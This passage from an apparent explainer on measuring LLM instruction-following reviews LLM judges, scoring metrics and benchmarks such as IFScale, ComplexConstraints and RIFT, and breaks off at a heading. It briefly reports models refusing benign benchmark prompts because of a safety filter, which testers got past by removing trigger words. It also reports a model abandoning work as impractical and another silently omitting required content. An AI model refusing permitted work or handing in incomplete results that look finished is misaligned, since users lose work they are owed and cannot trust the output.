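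When a model judges whether replies meet requirements about meaning, it is fair to compare its judgments with people's. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to judge the other requirements. Two experts graded 250 of the judged replies. Their agreement with GPT-4o-mini was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the two experts.

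Simple agreement with human labels can make a judge look better than it is, because most requirements in a typical reply are met. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 requirements from 141 instructions as met, partly met or not met. Seven judges gave the right label for 77% to 86% of them. But people had labelled 555 of the 653 as met, so a judge that answered "met" every time would have scored 85%. The judges did worst on the partly met requirements and labelled them "met" more often than "partly met", which hides dropped steps. Over five repeats, the share of requirements on which a judge's verdict changed at least once ranged from 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B.

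Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance. It averages the share of met requirements that the judge passes and the share of unmet ones that it fails, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%. Peng and colleagues used it to compare 18 judges with human labels. On research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 94.7%. On traces of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 89.4%. Human graders averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the traces against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as one trained person. Weaker judges scored between 62% and 80% on the traces.

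The results of Do and colleagues look much worse. On 200 runs by coding agents, their three judges agreed with the majority vote of three people about whether the agent had followed its instructions only 68.5% to 72% of the time. This is probably because each judge had to assess the whole task from a long log, while Peng and colleagues asked about one requirement at a time and had already removed the vague ones. Peng and colleagues' experiment on batching supports this explanation. When they put four or five requirements about a coding trace into one question, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points.

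Difficult requirements remain a problem for LLM judges even when checked one at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,486 requirements into an easy set, on which four LLM judges came to agree, and a hard set, on which they kept disagreeing. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set with 84.8%, but the labels for that set came from two models, one of which was o3, so its lead is hard to trust.

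All these judges are older than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. To find out, a tester can borrow a method from *SEQUOR* (2026), which paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks and had models write two answers to each pair, one meant to satisfy the requirement and one meant to violate it. People checked a sample of the answers, and the judges then had to identify which ones satisfied the requirement. For the supplier job, the tester could write phone transcripts with and without a proper confirmation.

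Even a fairly good judge can distort a test of a reliable agent. Suppose a judge catches 80% of dropped steps but wrongly fails 5% of completed ones, and the agent drops the step in 1% of runs. The judge then fails 5.75% of runs, and only about one in seven of those failures is real. If the same judge graded all ten supplier requirements, with independent errors, it would fail 40% of perfect runs. Using it only for the two requirements that need a judge lowers that to about 10%, and a person can review those failures. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote also helps a little. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes. Voting cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time.

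### Three scores from the same runs

Once each requirement has a verdict, there are several ways to add them up. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $m$ be the number of runs and $n_i$ the number of requirements that apply to run $i$. Requirement-level accuracy is the share of single requirements that the runs meet:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

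The strict pass rate is the share of runs that meet every requirement:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \prod_j s_{ij}.$$

The near-miss pass rate, which Panavas and colleagues write as pass@1 (N-1), is the share of runs with at most one failed requirement:

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\Bigl\{\,i : n_i - \sum_j s_{ij} \le 1\Bigr\}.$$

Suppose two imaginary models each set up ten suppliers, and all ten requirements apply every time. This table shows how many requirements each run failed:

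| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Model A stopped after entering the bank details in three runs, so those runs have no call, confirmation, email or log entry. Model B omitted the log entry in seven runs, and in one of them it also omitted the email.

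| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement-level accuracy | 88% | 92% |
| Strict pass rate | 70% | 30% |
| Near-miss pass rate | 70% | 90% |

Model A does clearly better on the strict pass rate and worse on the other two measures. The number of clean runs can't be inferred reliably from requirement-level accuracy, because it depends on how the failures are spread across runs. Model B's eight failures could have left anywhere from two to nine clean runs.

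PACIFIC shows how far apart the scores can be. Claude 4 Sonnet got more than 65% of individual instructions right but completed none of the chains in the hardest setting, which had 15 instructions and long outputs. This isn't surprising, because at 65% accuracy per instruction, $p^n$ predicts one perfect chain in about 640 attempts, and the setting had only 99 chains. The failures also partly reflect limited skill, since the models had to work out what each piece of code would do without running it.

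Requirement-level accuracy also depends on how finely the tester splits the instruction. If the call and its confirmation counted as one requirement, model A would score 90% and model B 91% for the same behavior, while their strict pass rates would not change. Requirement-level accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare results from different tests. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a prompt on the same checklist, or for work that a person will finish anyway.

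The near-miss pass rate helps a tester see whether one repair could fix most failed runs, but the tester also needs the failures broken down by requirement. Nearly all of model B's failures involve the log, so having ordinary software write the log entry would raise its strict pass rate from 30% to 90%. If the missing requirement had been different each time, the near-miss rate would have been the same, but no single repair would have fixed most of the failures.

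The strict pass rate suits unattended work in which any omission makes the result unusable. In this example, it would lead the purchasing department to choose model A, which is the wrong choice because model A failed to phone three of the ten suppliers, while model B phoned them all. A better measure for the department would be a separate strict pass rate for the requirements that protect it from serious losses, such as the duplicate search, the approval, the call and its confirmation. On those requirements, model A scores 70% and model B 100%, although model B's true failure rate could still be as high as 26% after only ten runs without a failure.

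### When skipping a step is right

Suppose the head of finance messages the agent halfway through the job to say that finance has already called the supplier and confirmed the account. If the head of finance has authority over the procedure, the agent no longer needs to call. If the same message comes from the employee who wants the supplier paid quickly, the agent still has to call.

In the exit-interview task, for example, the author of the company's procedures changes some of them by email, and the request tells the agent to treat these changes as authoritative, so an agent that follows the original text fails. A verifier for a step that someone can waive therefore needs an exception. It should accept a missing call if an authorized person waived it, the waiver covers this supplier, and the waiver arrived before the call was due. The tester then leaves the requirement out of that run's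 total, as with an approval that the order didn't need.

A step can also be redundant, which is harder to establish. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, studied this in workflows where one model plans, two propose answers, another reviews them and a last one writes the summary. They call a skip safe if the result scores at least as well as that of the full workflow:

$$R^{\text{skip}} \ge R^{\text{full}}.$$

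Logs of complete runs cannot show whether this holds. Two workflows could have identical logs even if the review was useless in one and essential in the other, because the logs include no runs without the review. The team therefore ran each task in full and then again with one component removed. They used these pairs to train a simple statistical model to predict when skipping a component would be safe, and they added fixed conditions. In one set of programming tasks, for example, the workflow could skip the review only if both proposed programs passed the available tests.

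With the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, this saved between 9% and 31% of the tokens in six settings, and average accuracy stayed the same or rose. Skipping the review without such conditions was riskier and lowered the pass rate on 100 programming tasks from 63% to 61%. In both tasks that failed as a result, the two models had written the same faulty program. Their agreement suggested that the review was unnecessary, but it would have fixed the program.

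The designers of these workflows had made the components optional in advance. An agent that decides a required phone call is redundant has still dropped a step. The paired test would also be a poor way to decide whether to stop requiring the call, because fraud is so rare that a test with 100 suppliers would probably include no cases.

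## Testing how many requirements a model meets in one reply

A tester can find out how many requirements a model can handle by adding more until the model starts to leave some out. The model gets the same task each time, first with one requirement, then with five, ten and so on, and verifiers check each reply. The requirements are independent, so the model can meet any of them without first meeting another. The tester needs no tools or simulated company because the model does the whole task in one reply.

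This kind of test is easy to run, and several groups ran versions of it in 2025 and 2026. Their results seem to disagree. In one test, GPT-5.5 met 99% of 5,000 requirements, while in another it failed more than half the time once it had seven requirements.

### Five hundred words in a business report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. Their benchmark, IFScale, takes its vocabulary of 500 words from American companies' annual reports. The lists grew from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each length. Only the exact word counted, so "accountable" was an error if the list had "accountability". This table shows the share of words that some of the models included:

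| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 95% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94% | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49% | 22% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27% | 9% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result at 500 words, 68.9%, which the paper's summary gives as 68%. Accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before they answer, included nearly everything up to 150 words or more, then got worse quickly and varied more from run to run. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a steady rate. Weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off at around 7 to 15%.

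As the lists grew, models increasingly left words out instead of using them in the wrong form. With a list of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it altered. More reasoning helped. With 250 words, o3 scored 92% at medium reasoning effort and 98% at high effort. At high effort, however, it took 220 seconds per report, compared with 26 seconds for a list of ten words.

These scores are the percentage of individual requirements met. Gemini included 98.4% of the 100 required words, so it left out one or two per report on average. If its omissions were independent, only about one report in five would include all 100 words.

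### The 2026 rerun

IFScale's results are now mainly of historical interest. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). It started with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the original models that were still available. Their scores came within 3 percentage points of the originals on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words, so the decline in the original test was real.

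Newer models included all 500 words, which left nothing to measure. Arize doubled the list, doubled it again, and eventually needed a vocabulary of 10,000 words before the newer models clearly got worse. They also failed in different ways:

| Model | Where it began to fail | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 750 words; nearly half missing at 2,000 | It omitted words |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before 5,000 words, where about half were missing | It omitted words, and many requests ended in a refusal |
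| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past 5,000 words | It used up its output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Past 5,000 words; 99% included until then, apart from a dip at 4,000 | It sometimes stopped partway and said that the full report was impractical |

Claude's refusals came mostly from a safety filter that reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", rather than from trouble following instructions. Longer lists were more likely to contain such a combination. Arize removed the suspicious words and retried the requests that still failed, so the Claude results cover only the attempts that got past the filter.

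DeepSeek's failures are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a long report can look finished even when it lacks 40% of its required words. A reader will notice at once that Gemini's report is missing, and can learn from GPT-5.5's message what it left undone. GPT-5.5's objection has some merit, since it is strange to ask for a coherent report with thousands of arbitrary words and no stated subject.

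Arize concluded that the limit had risen from 200 or 300 requirements to about 2,000 in a year. The improvement is too large to be noise, but the thresholds are rough because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek. Arize treats the result as evidence that models can work with very long instruction files. It cautions that including required words is only a stand-in for following instructions, so the test doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in those files.

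### Ten different requirements at once

Few real prompts consist of hundreds of near-identical items. The main test by Harada and colleagues has more variety, with 216 writing tasks and one to ten compatible requirements per prompt, such as a set number of bullet points, a minimum length or a ban on commas. Each task stayed the same as its requirements increased, so harder tasks can't explain the decline. The models are old, but the decline is clear:

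| Model | Strict pass rate, 1 requirement | Strict pass rate, 5 | Strict pass rate, 10 | Requirement-level accuracy, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| o3-mini (low reasoning effort) | 97% | 81% | 53% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |

All five models do about equally well with one requirement. With ten, o3-mini at high effort meets all ten in most replies, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never does. This gap did not appear on IFEval's shorter prompts, where GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 84%.

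The formula $p^n$ works here only if $p$ is measured when the model has all $n$ requirements at once. GPT-4o met 94% of requirements when it had one at a time, and $0.94^{10}$ predicts that 54% of its replies would meet all ten. Only 21% did. When it had ten requirements together, it met 85% of them, and $0.85^{10}$ predicts 20%. So the failures were close to independent, but requirements were harder to meet when there were ten of them. Testing each requirement separately and multiplying the pass rates will greatly overestimate how many replies meet them all.

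Adding requirements can make a model almost stop meeting one it usually meets. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models had to solve small programming problems while following up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it had to follow five others as well. GPT-4o met all six rules in 68% of its programs, so it was possible to follow them together.

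Harada and colleagues could also predict the strict pass rate from the number of requirements alone, with a logistic curve:

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bn)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requirements, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine requirements predicted the result for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. When fitted only to prompts with up to five, it was off by 15 points. Fitting a curve can save some testing, but extrapolating far beyond the counts in the data is risky.

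Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tried longer lists on newer models. Each model wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, an exact first word, an exact closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. All the others required or banned a word. Eliav collected 160 essays per model at each count, and the table shows the strict pass rate:

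| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

No model wrote an essay that met every rule when given 120 or 160 rules. With 40 rules, 24% of Sonnet 5's essays met all of them, which is the rate expected if it met each rule about 96.5% of the time and its failures were independent.

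### Requirements that block each other

Anand and Chattaraj tested three models on random combinations of up to 20 requirements. They left in the combinations that conflict, arguing that real prompts don't get such screening either. With open-ended requests for advice, requirement-level accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | 1 requirement | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
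| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

The test has 24 types of requirement but uses only 22, because the other two need an LLM judge. A prompt with 20 requirements therefore includes nearly all of them, usually including JSON output and most of the nine types that are impossible to meet in JSON. According to the paper's list of impossible pairs, no reply to such a prompt can meet more than 80 to 90% of the requirements, and a reply in JSON can meet at most 60%. Sonnet's result of 60% may therefore be due as much to the prompts as to the model. Impossible pairs alone can't explain GPT-5-mini's result of 20%.

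Anand and Chattaraj also found that, among the pairs of requirements that could be met together, about 12% failed much more often than the separate results would predict. For example, Sonnet always met two requirements separately: writing exactly five bullet points, and including a section headed "Assumptions" with at least two items. It never met both in the same reply, although it could have done so by making the assumptions two of the five bullets.

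The models' ranking also depended on the task. On programming problems with 20 requirements, GPT-5-mini scored 44%, close to Sonnet's 45% and ahead of Gemini's 34%.

### One section or the whole document

The number of requirements matters less if each one applies to a small part of the text. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, had 17 models write documents on encyclopedia topics. In most tasks the prompt included an outline and attached each requirement to one section, for example that the section on history should be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the remaining tasks there was no outline, and every requirement applied to the whole document. The scores below are close to requirement-level accuracy, with a small part for following the outline:

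| Model | Requirements on single sections | Requirements on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

Nearly every strong model did worse on the tasks without an outline, even though these had at most ten requirements, about a tenth as many as the outlined tasks. When Goldstein and colleagues looked only at tasks with ten requirements or fewer, the gap remained for all but one of the models compared. GPT-5 nano, a small model, did better overall on the tasks without an outline, probably because the outlined tasks had too many requirements for it.

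Goldstein and colleagues also measured whether adding requirements to other sections made a section worse. They generated the same documents at four levels of requirement density. When a section's own requirements had not increased, each step up in density lowered its score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Strong models can apparently handle a long list one section at a time.

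The absolute scores are probably too high. An LLM judge decided whether each text covered the required content. When people checked 305 of its verdicts, they considered 78 requirements unmet, but the judge had marked only 33 of those as unmet. The pipeline that generated the tasks didn't check all the requirements in a prompt against each other, so conflicting requirements may account for some of the failures.

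### Order, format and surrounding text

A common piece of advice is to put the most important requirements first. In IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared the error rate in the last third of each list with the rate in the first third. The ratio was highest for lists of about 150 to 200 words, where most models were beginning to struggle and missed late words more often than early ones. On the longest lists, it fell back towards 1 because the models were missing words throughout the list.

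Later results don't support a general rule about position. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* used up to 20 requirements of 21 types and found that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models met early requirements more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models met late ones more often. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) shuffled up to 12 mixed requirements and found almost no relation between a requirement's position and whether the model met it. The bias may be fading as models improve. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the order of information in prompts more generally, found strong effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason before answering. It is safest to shuffle the list in every test prompt, so that position can't favour one requirement over another.

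Eliav presented each list of rules as markdown (plain text with simple symbols for headings and bullets), unmarked text, continuous prose or a table, and found that no format worked best for every model. For most models, the format changed requirement-level accuracy by only 2 or 3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, scoring 18 points lower with prose than with unmarked text at 40 rules. Many of its replies to the prose version contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

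Moving the rules from the system prompt, where developers put lasting instructions, to the user's message had effects of a similar size or larger. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 6.6 points and Gemini lost 8.7, while Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. A company that switches models should therefore repeat the test with its own prompt rather than assume the old layout is still best.

Models can also miss information when a prompt is long. Eliav tested this by asking the models about facts in an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens. They answered almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Haiku found 38% of the facts when the encyclopedia was in unmarked text, but 82 to 87% in the other formats. The test measured looking up facts rather than following rules, but a model has to do both when a rule refers to a long document.

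### Why ten requirements can be harder than 5,000

Vasileva's test is the most useful for explaining the conflicting results, because it includes all four of the newer models that Arize tested. It has 36 types of requirement, all checked by code. One prompt, for example, asks for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The last column gives the number of requirements at which fewer than half the replies met all of them:

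| Model | Words only (Arize) | Mixed requirements (Vasileva) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% included up to 5,000 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half included at 5,000 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Omissions from about 750 | 3 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Arize reports requirement-level accuracy, while Vasileva's thresholds depend on the strict pass rate. If GPT-5.5 leaves out 50 of 5,000 words, it scores 99% by Arize's method and zero by Vasileva's.

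Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 met only 80% of Vasileva's requirements even when each one counted separately. The requirements themselves are also harder. Once a model has written "revenue" somewhere in a report, it has met that requirement whatever it writes afterwards, and it can make the report as long as it needs to fit in every word on the list. But it can break a requirement for exactly three paragraphs or 50 words at any point until the reply ends, for example by adding a sentence to fit in a missing word. Vasileva found that, relative to their original pass rates, requirements on structure declined about twice as much per added requirement as requirements on vocabulary did. Models kept following simple prohibitions well, such as a ban on one word, so the difficulty seems to come more from counting and tracking than from having to apply a rule to the whole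 text.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) shows more clearly that the limit depends on how much work each rule involves. Each rule in the test told GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. It could follow only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing, which meant applying the same kind of rule more often.

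Mixed requirements also share features of the text. Vasileva found that failures within a reply were nearly independent, and that the weak links between them came mostly from such shared features. A wrong number of sentences, for example, fails every requirement that refers to it. On average across 15 models, requirement-level accuracy with $k$ requirements followed the curve

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

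With eight requirements, this gives an accuracy of 41%, and the models met all eight in 5.7% of replies. If every model had a 41% chance of meeting each requirement on every prompt, independently of the others, the models would meet all eight in under 0.1% of replies. The actual figure is higher, probably because the average combines a few strong models, which produced most of the complete replies, with many weak ones that produced hardly any.

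The curve starts at 72%, so the average model failed more than a quarter of these requirements even when it had only one to meet. Many of the failures were therefore not omissions. A reply with 48 words instead of 50 fails the check, but the model clearly tried, so by the definition of a dropped step this is a lack of skill. A word missing from Arize's reports, in contrast, is usually an omission. The thresholds of three to seven requirements show how often a model meets every requirement, but they exaggerate how often it ignores one.

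The thresholds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are doubtful for another reason. The models had to put their answers between special tags, but Gemini did so in only 47% of replies and DeepSeek in 73%. When the tags were missing, the verifiers scored the entire reply, which could include the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's strong results in LIFT suggest that this lowered its scores a lot. Leaving out the tags is also a failure to follow instructions, but software that extracts the answer another way could fix the problem.

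### What a buyer can learn from this test

Real instructions are closer to AgentIF's dozen or so requirements than to a business report with 5,000 compulsory words, and the models in these tests still differ a great deal at around ten mixed requirements. A buyer can use the test to find out whether a model can handle the buyer's own kind of prompt, and how many more requirements it could handle before it starts to fail. The test can also help the buyer choose a level of reasoning effort. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its strict pass rate at ten requirements from 53% to 78%, which may justify a slower and more expensive reply.

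Suppose the purchasing department wants a model to write emails telling requesters about new suppliers. Each email must give the supplier's name and number, state the payment terms, stay under 120 words, leave out the bank details and end with a contact address. The department could write 50 requests, remove any conflicting requirements, and run the requests with two, four, six and eight requirements in random order. Harada and colleagues found that about 50 tasks at each count were enough for a stable curve. Refusals and empty replies should count as failures, since the requester gets no email either way. The department should record which requirements fail as well as how many, because a model that sometimes writes 125 words is much less of a problem than one that includes the bank details.

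Fifty tasks for each number of requirements are enough to separate a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, but far too few to show that failures are rarer than 1%. Published results can't make up for the missing tasks, because they come from different prompts and from models that soon go out of date. For example, none of these tests includes the four models from Rupawalla's banking jobs.

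The test also leaves out most of what an agent does. The model sees all the requirements before it starts to write, and none depends on the result of an earlier step. A reasoning model can plan the whole reply and check the list before it answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did in an example that Harada and colleagues reproduce. An agent setting up a supplier learns halfway through whether there is a duplicate or whether finance has approved, and it can't revise a payment or a phone call the way it can revise a draft. Of the ten requirements in the supplier job, this test covers only the content of the email.

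## Testing requirements that depend on one another or must be done in order

In the supplier job, one mistake can affect whether the agent meets the other requirements, whereas leaving one word out of a business report doesn't affect the rest. If the agent misreads the $8,000 order as $800, it creates the record without asking finance for approval, which is required only for orders above $5,000. The agent has dropped a step, but reminding it about approvals wouldn't have prevented this, because it applied the rule correctly to the wrong amount.

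Dependence also changes what a score means. Take ten steps that each use the result of the one before, and a model that does each step correctly 95% of the time. It gets through all ten in $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of attempts, just as it would if the steps were independent. But a mistake at step 3 also spoils the results of steps 4 to 10, so the result of step $j$ is right only if the first $j$ steps all are. For a chain of $n$ steps, requirement-level accuracy is therefore

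$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p^{\,j},$$

which comes to 76% here instead of 95%. The model is equally careful in both cases, but the checks count one mistake several times. To avoid this, a tester can check each step against the values the model had when it reached that step.

### Six kinds of requirement

ComplexConstraints is a test of instructions whose parts affect each other. Surge AI sorts the requirements in it into six types and illustrates them with ordinary work:

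| Type | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Something that applies only in certain circumstances | A customer gets an automatic refund if the balance is below a threshold, unless the fraud score is too high |
| Planning | An arrangement that satisfies several conditions at once | A film schedule has to suit five actors, the daylight, travel times and equipment rentals |
| Multistep | A series of steps that each use the previous result | A reimbursement needs an expense category, then a currency conversion, then the daily cap |
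| Negative | The absence of something | A company's disclosure must not reveal anything it hasn't publicly filed |
| Implicit | Something a competent professional would do unasked | Staff whose religion forbids pork don't get assigned to prepare it |
| Explicit | Something the instruction states directly | A named employee has a certain day off |

Implicit requirements are hard to fit into a test of whether a model did everything it was told, because the instruction doesn't state them. Failing one is a sign of poor judgment more than of a dropped step. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, labelled each requirement as explicit or implicit, which would let a tester score the two separately. Surge AI's description of the public file doesn't list those labels among its columns, so a tester may have to add them again.

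### A restaurant's weekly schedule

One prompt comes from the owner of an Indian restaurant who needs a weekly staff schedule. It has 18 requirements, many of which matter only in combination. They cover the languages staff need in the dining room and kitchen, religious restrictions on preparing pork, a dishwasher on every night shift, extra dining-room staff whenever somebody is in training, individual days off, and a minimum number of people that varies by shift.

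A small invented version shows why. A kitchen needs one cook for pork, one for everything else and a dishwasher. Three people are available. Amir cooks anything but pork, Ben cooks anything, and Carla only washes dishes. The only arrangement that works is for Ben to cook the pork, Amir to cook everything else and Carla to wash dishes.

Now suppose a line elsewhere in the prompt gives Ben Fridays off. The model has to replace him with Dina, another cook, who was on Friday lunch. That leaves lunch one person short, so the model must find someone else who has the right language skills and doesn't have Friday off.

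If a model misses Ben's day off, its schedule will look complete and break only one rule. Deleting Ben's shift at the end breaks two others, because nobody cooks the pork and the kitchen is below its minimum. A model could fix an omission in the word-list tests by adding a sentence, but here it may have to redo the whole week's schedule.

Spending limits can depend on one another in the same way. Another prompt asks for furniture for a team of six on a £3,000 budget. Each person except the boss has a £500 limit, and desk plants don't count towards it. If the boss is one of the six and the other five each spend their full £500, only £500 remains for the boss's furniture and for all the plants, if they come out of the same total. A model that checks each person's limit but never adds up the total can easily overspend.

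Some schedules can't be filled completely, and a good reply then fills what it can and marks the shifts that are still short of staff. On another restaurant task, with tight availability and labour laws for minors, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote "NEED COVERAGE" in every shift. After training on similar prompts, it flagged only the shifts that could not be fully staffed.

### How the test works and what models scored

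Experts in various kinds of work wrote the 75 prompts from scratch. For each prompt, an expert wrote a reference reply and 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion is the smallest meaningful unit, because splitting further can give partial credit to a confidently wrong answer.

An LLM judge grades the replies. To test a criterion, its author graded the reference reply by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. The author then edited the reply to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration. The author fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely.

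This procedure finds badly worded criteria, but it tests each one on only a couple of replies. With so many criteria, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will still fail some perfect replies.

Surge AI's launch announcement put the top models at under 40%, and its leaderboard of 3 June 2026 had one just above that. The scores are strict pass rates:

| Model | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% |
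| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.8% |

With only 75 prompts, the test can't reliably rank the first three models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance, but the published table doesn't give the reasoning effort for either model, so different settings may explain part of the gap.

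Models may also differ much less on single requirements than in their overall pass rates. With 19 independent criteria, a model that met each one 95% of the time would pass by meeting all of them about 38% of the time, while a model that met each one 85% of the time would pass about 5% of the time.

### The same questions in a different order

ComplexConstraints mixes many kinds of difficulty, so it can't isolate the effect of order. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) isolates it by giving models the same questions in two arrangements. Each prompt contains 10 to 300 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and each question ends with an arrow to the one the model should answer next. In the sequential version, the arrows lead from question 1 to 2 to 3 and so on. In the jumping version, they skip ahead by a fixed distance $k$ and wrap around at the end. With five questions and $k = 2$,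 for example, the order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The path visits every question once as long as $k$ and the number of questions have no common factor greater than 1.

Jaffe and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts of each kind on six open-weight models, and also asked the questions one at a time:

| Model | One at a time | In sequence | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 55% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 80% | 52% | 9% |
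| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 75% | 40% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 67% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 56% | 27% | 2% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 72% (in percentage points), compares jumping prompts with single questions. Much of that drop comes from asking many questions at once. The effect of order alone, which is the difference between the last two columns, is still large, at 13 to 43 points across the models. The models trained to reason did better on jumping prompts than otherwise similar models that weren't, but even the best of them got only 14% right.

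The scoring makes the failures look worse than they are. Models had to output only a comma-separated list of answers, without question numbers, and the grader checked each answer by its position. If a model skips question 10 of 155 and answers the rest correctly, nearly every answer after the ninth is in the wrong place, and the model scores about 6%. Depending on the model, 33% to 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to other questions in the prompt. In a real workflow, one skipped item would rarely cause this many errors, because the records have labels.

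Other failures were genuine omissions. On long jumping prompts, some models lost track of where they had been, treated the task as finished and stopped early, while others returned nothing. In one example, gpt-oss-20b struggled with a few questions and then wrote that it was unable to comply. Nearly all the correct answers on jumping prompts came within about the first 20 questions.

*Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) then tests better prompts as a fix, including some that make the model write out its path before answering. Coverage, which measures whether the model attempts all the required questions, rose from about 21% to 90%, while accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. The models dropped far fewer questions but still usually couldn't answer them in the right places, so a test that counted only missing steps would have made the problem look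 nearly solved.

### Written procedures of up to 95 steps

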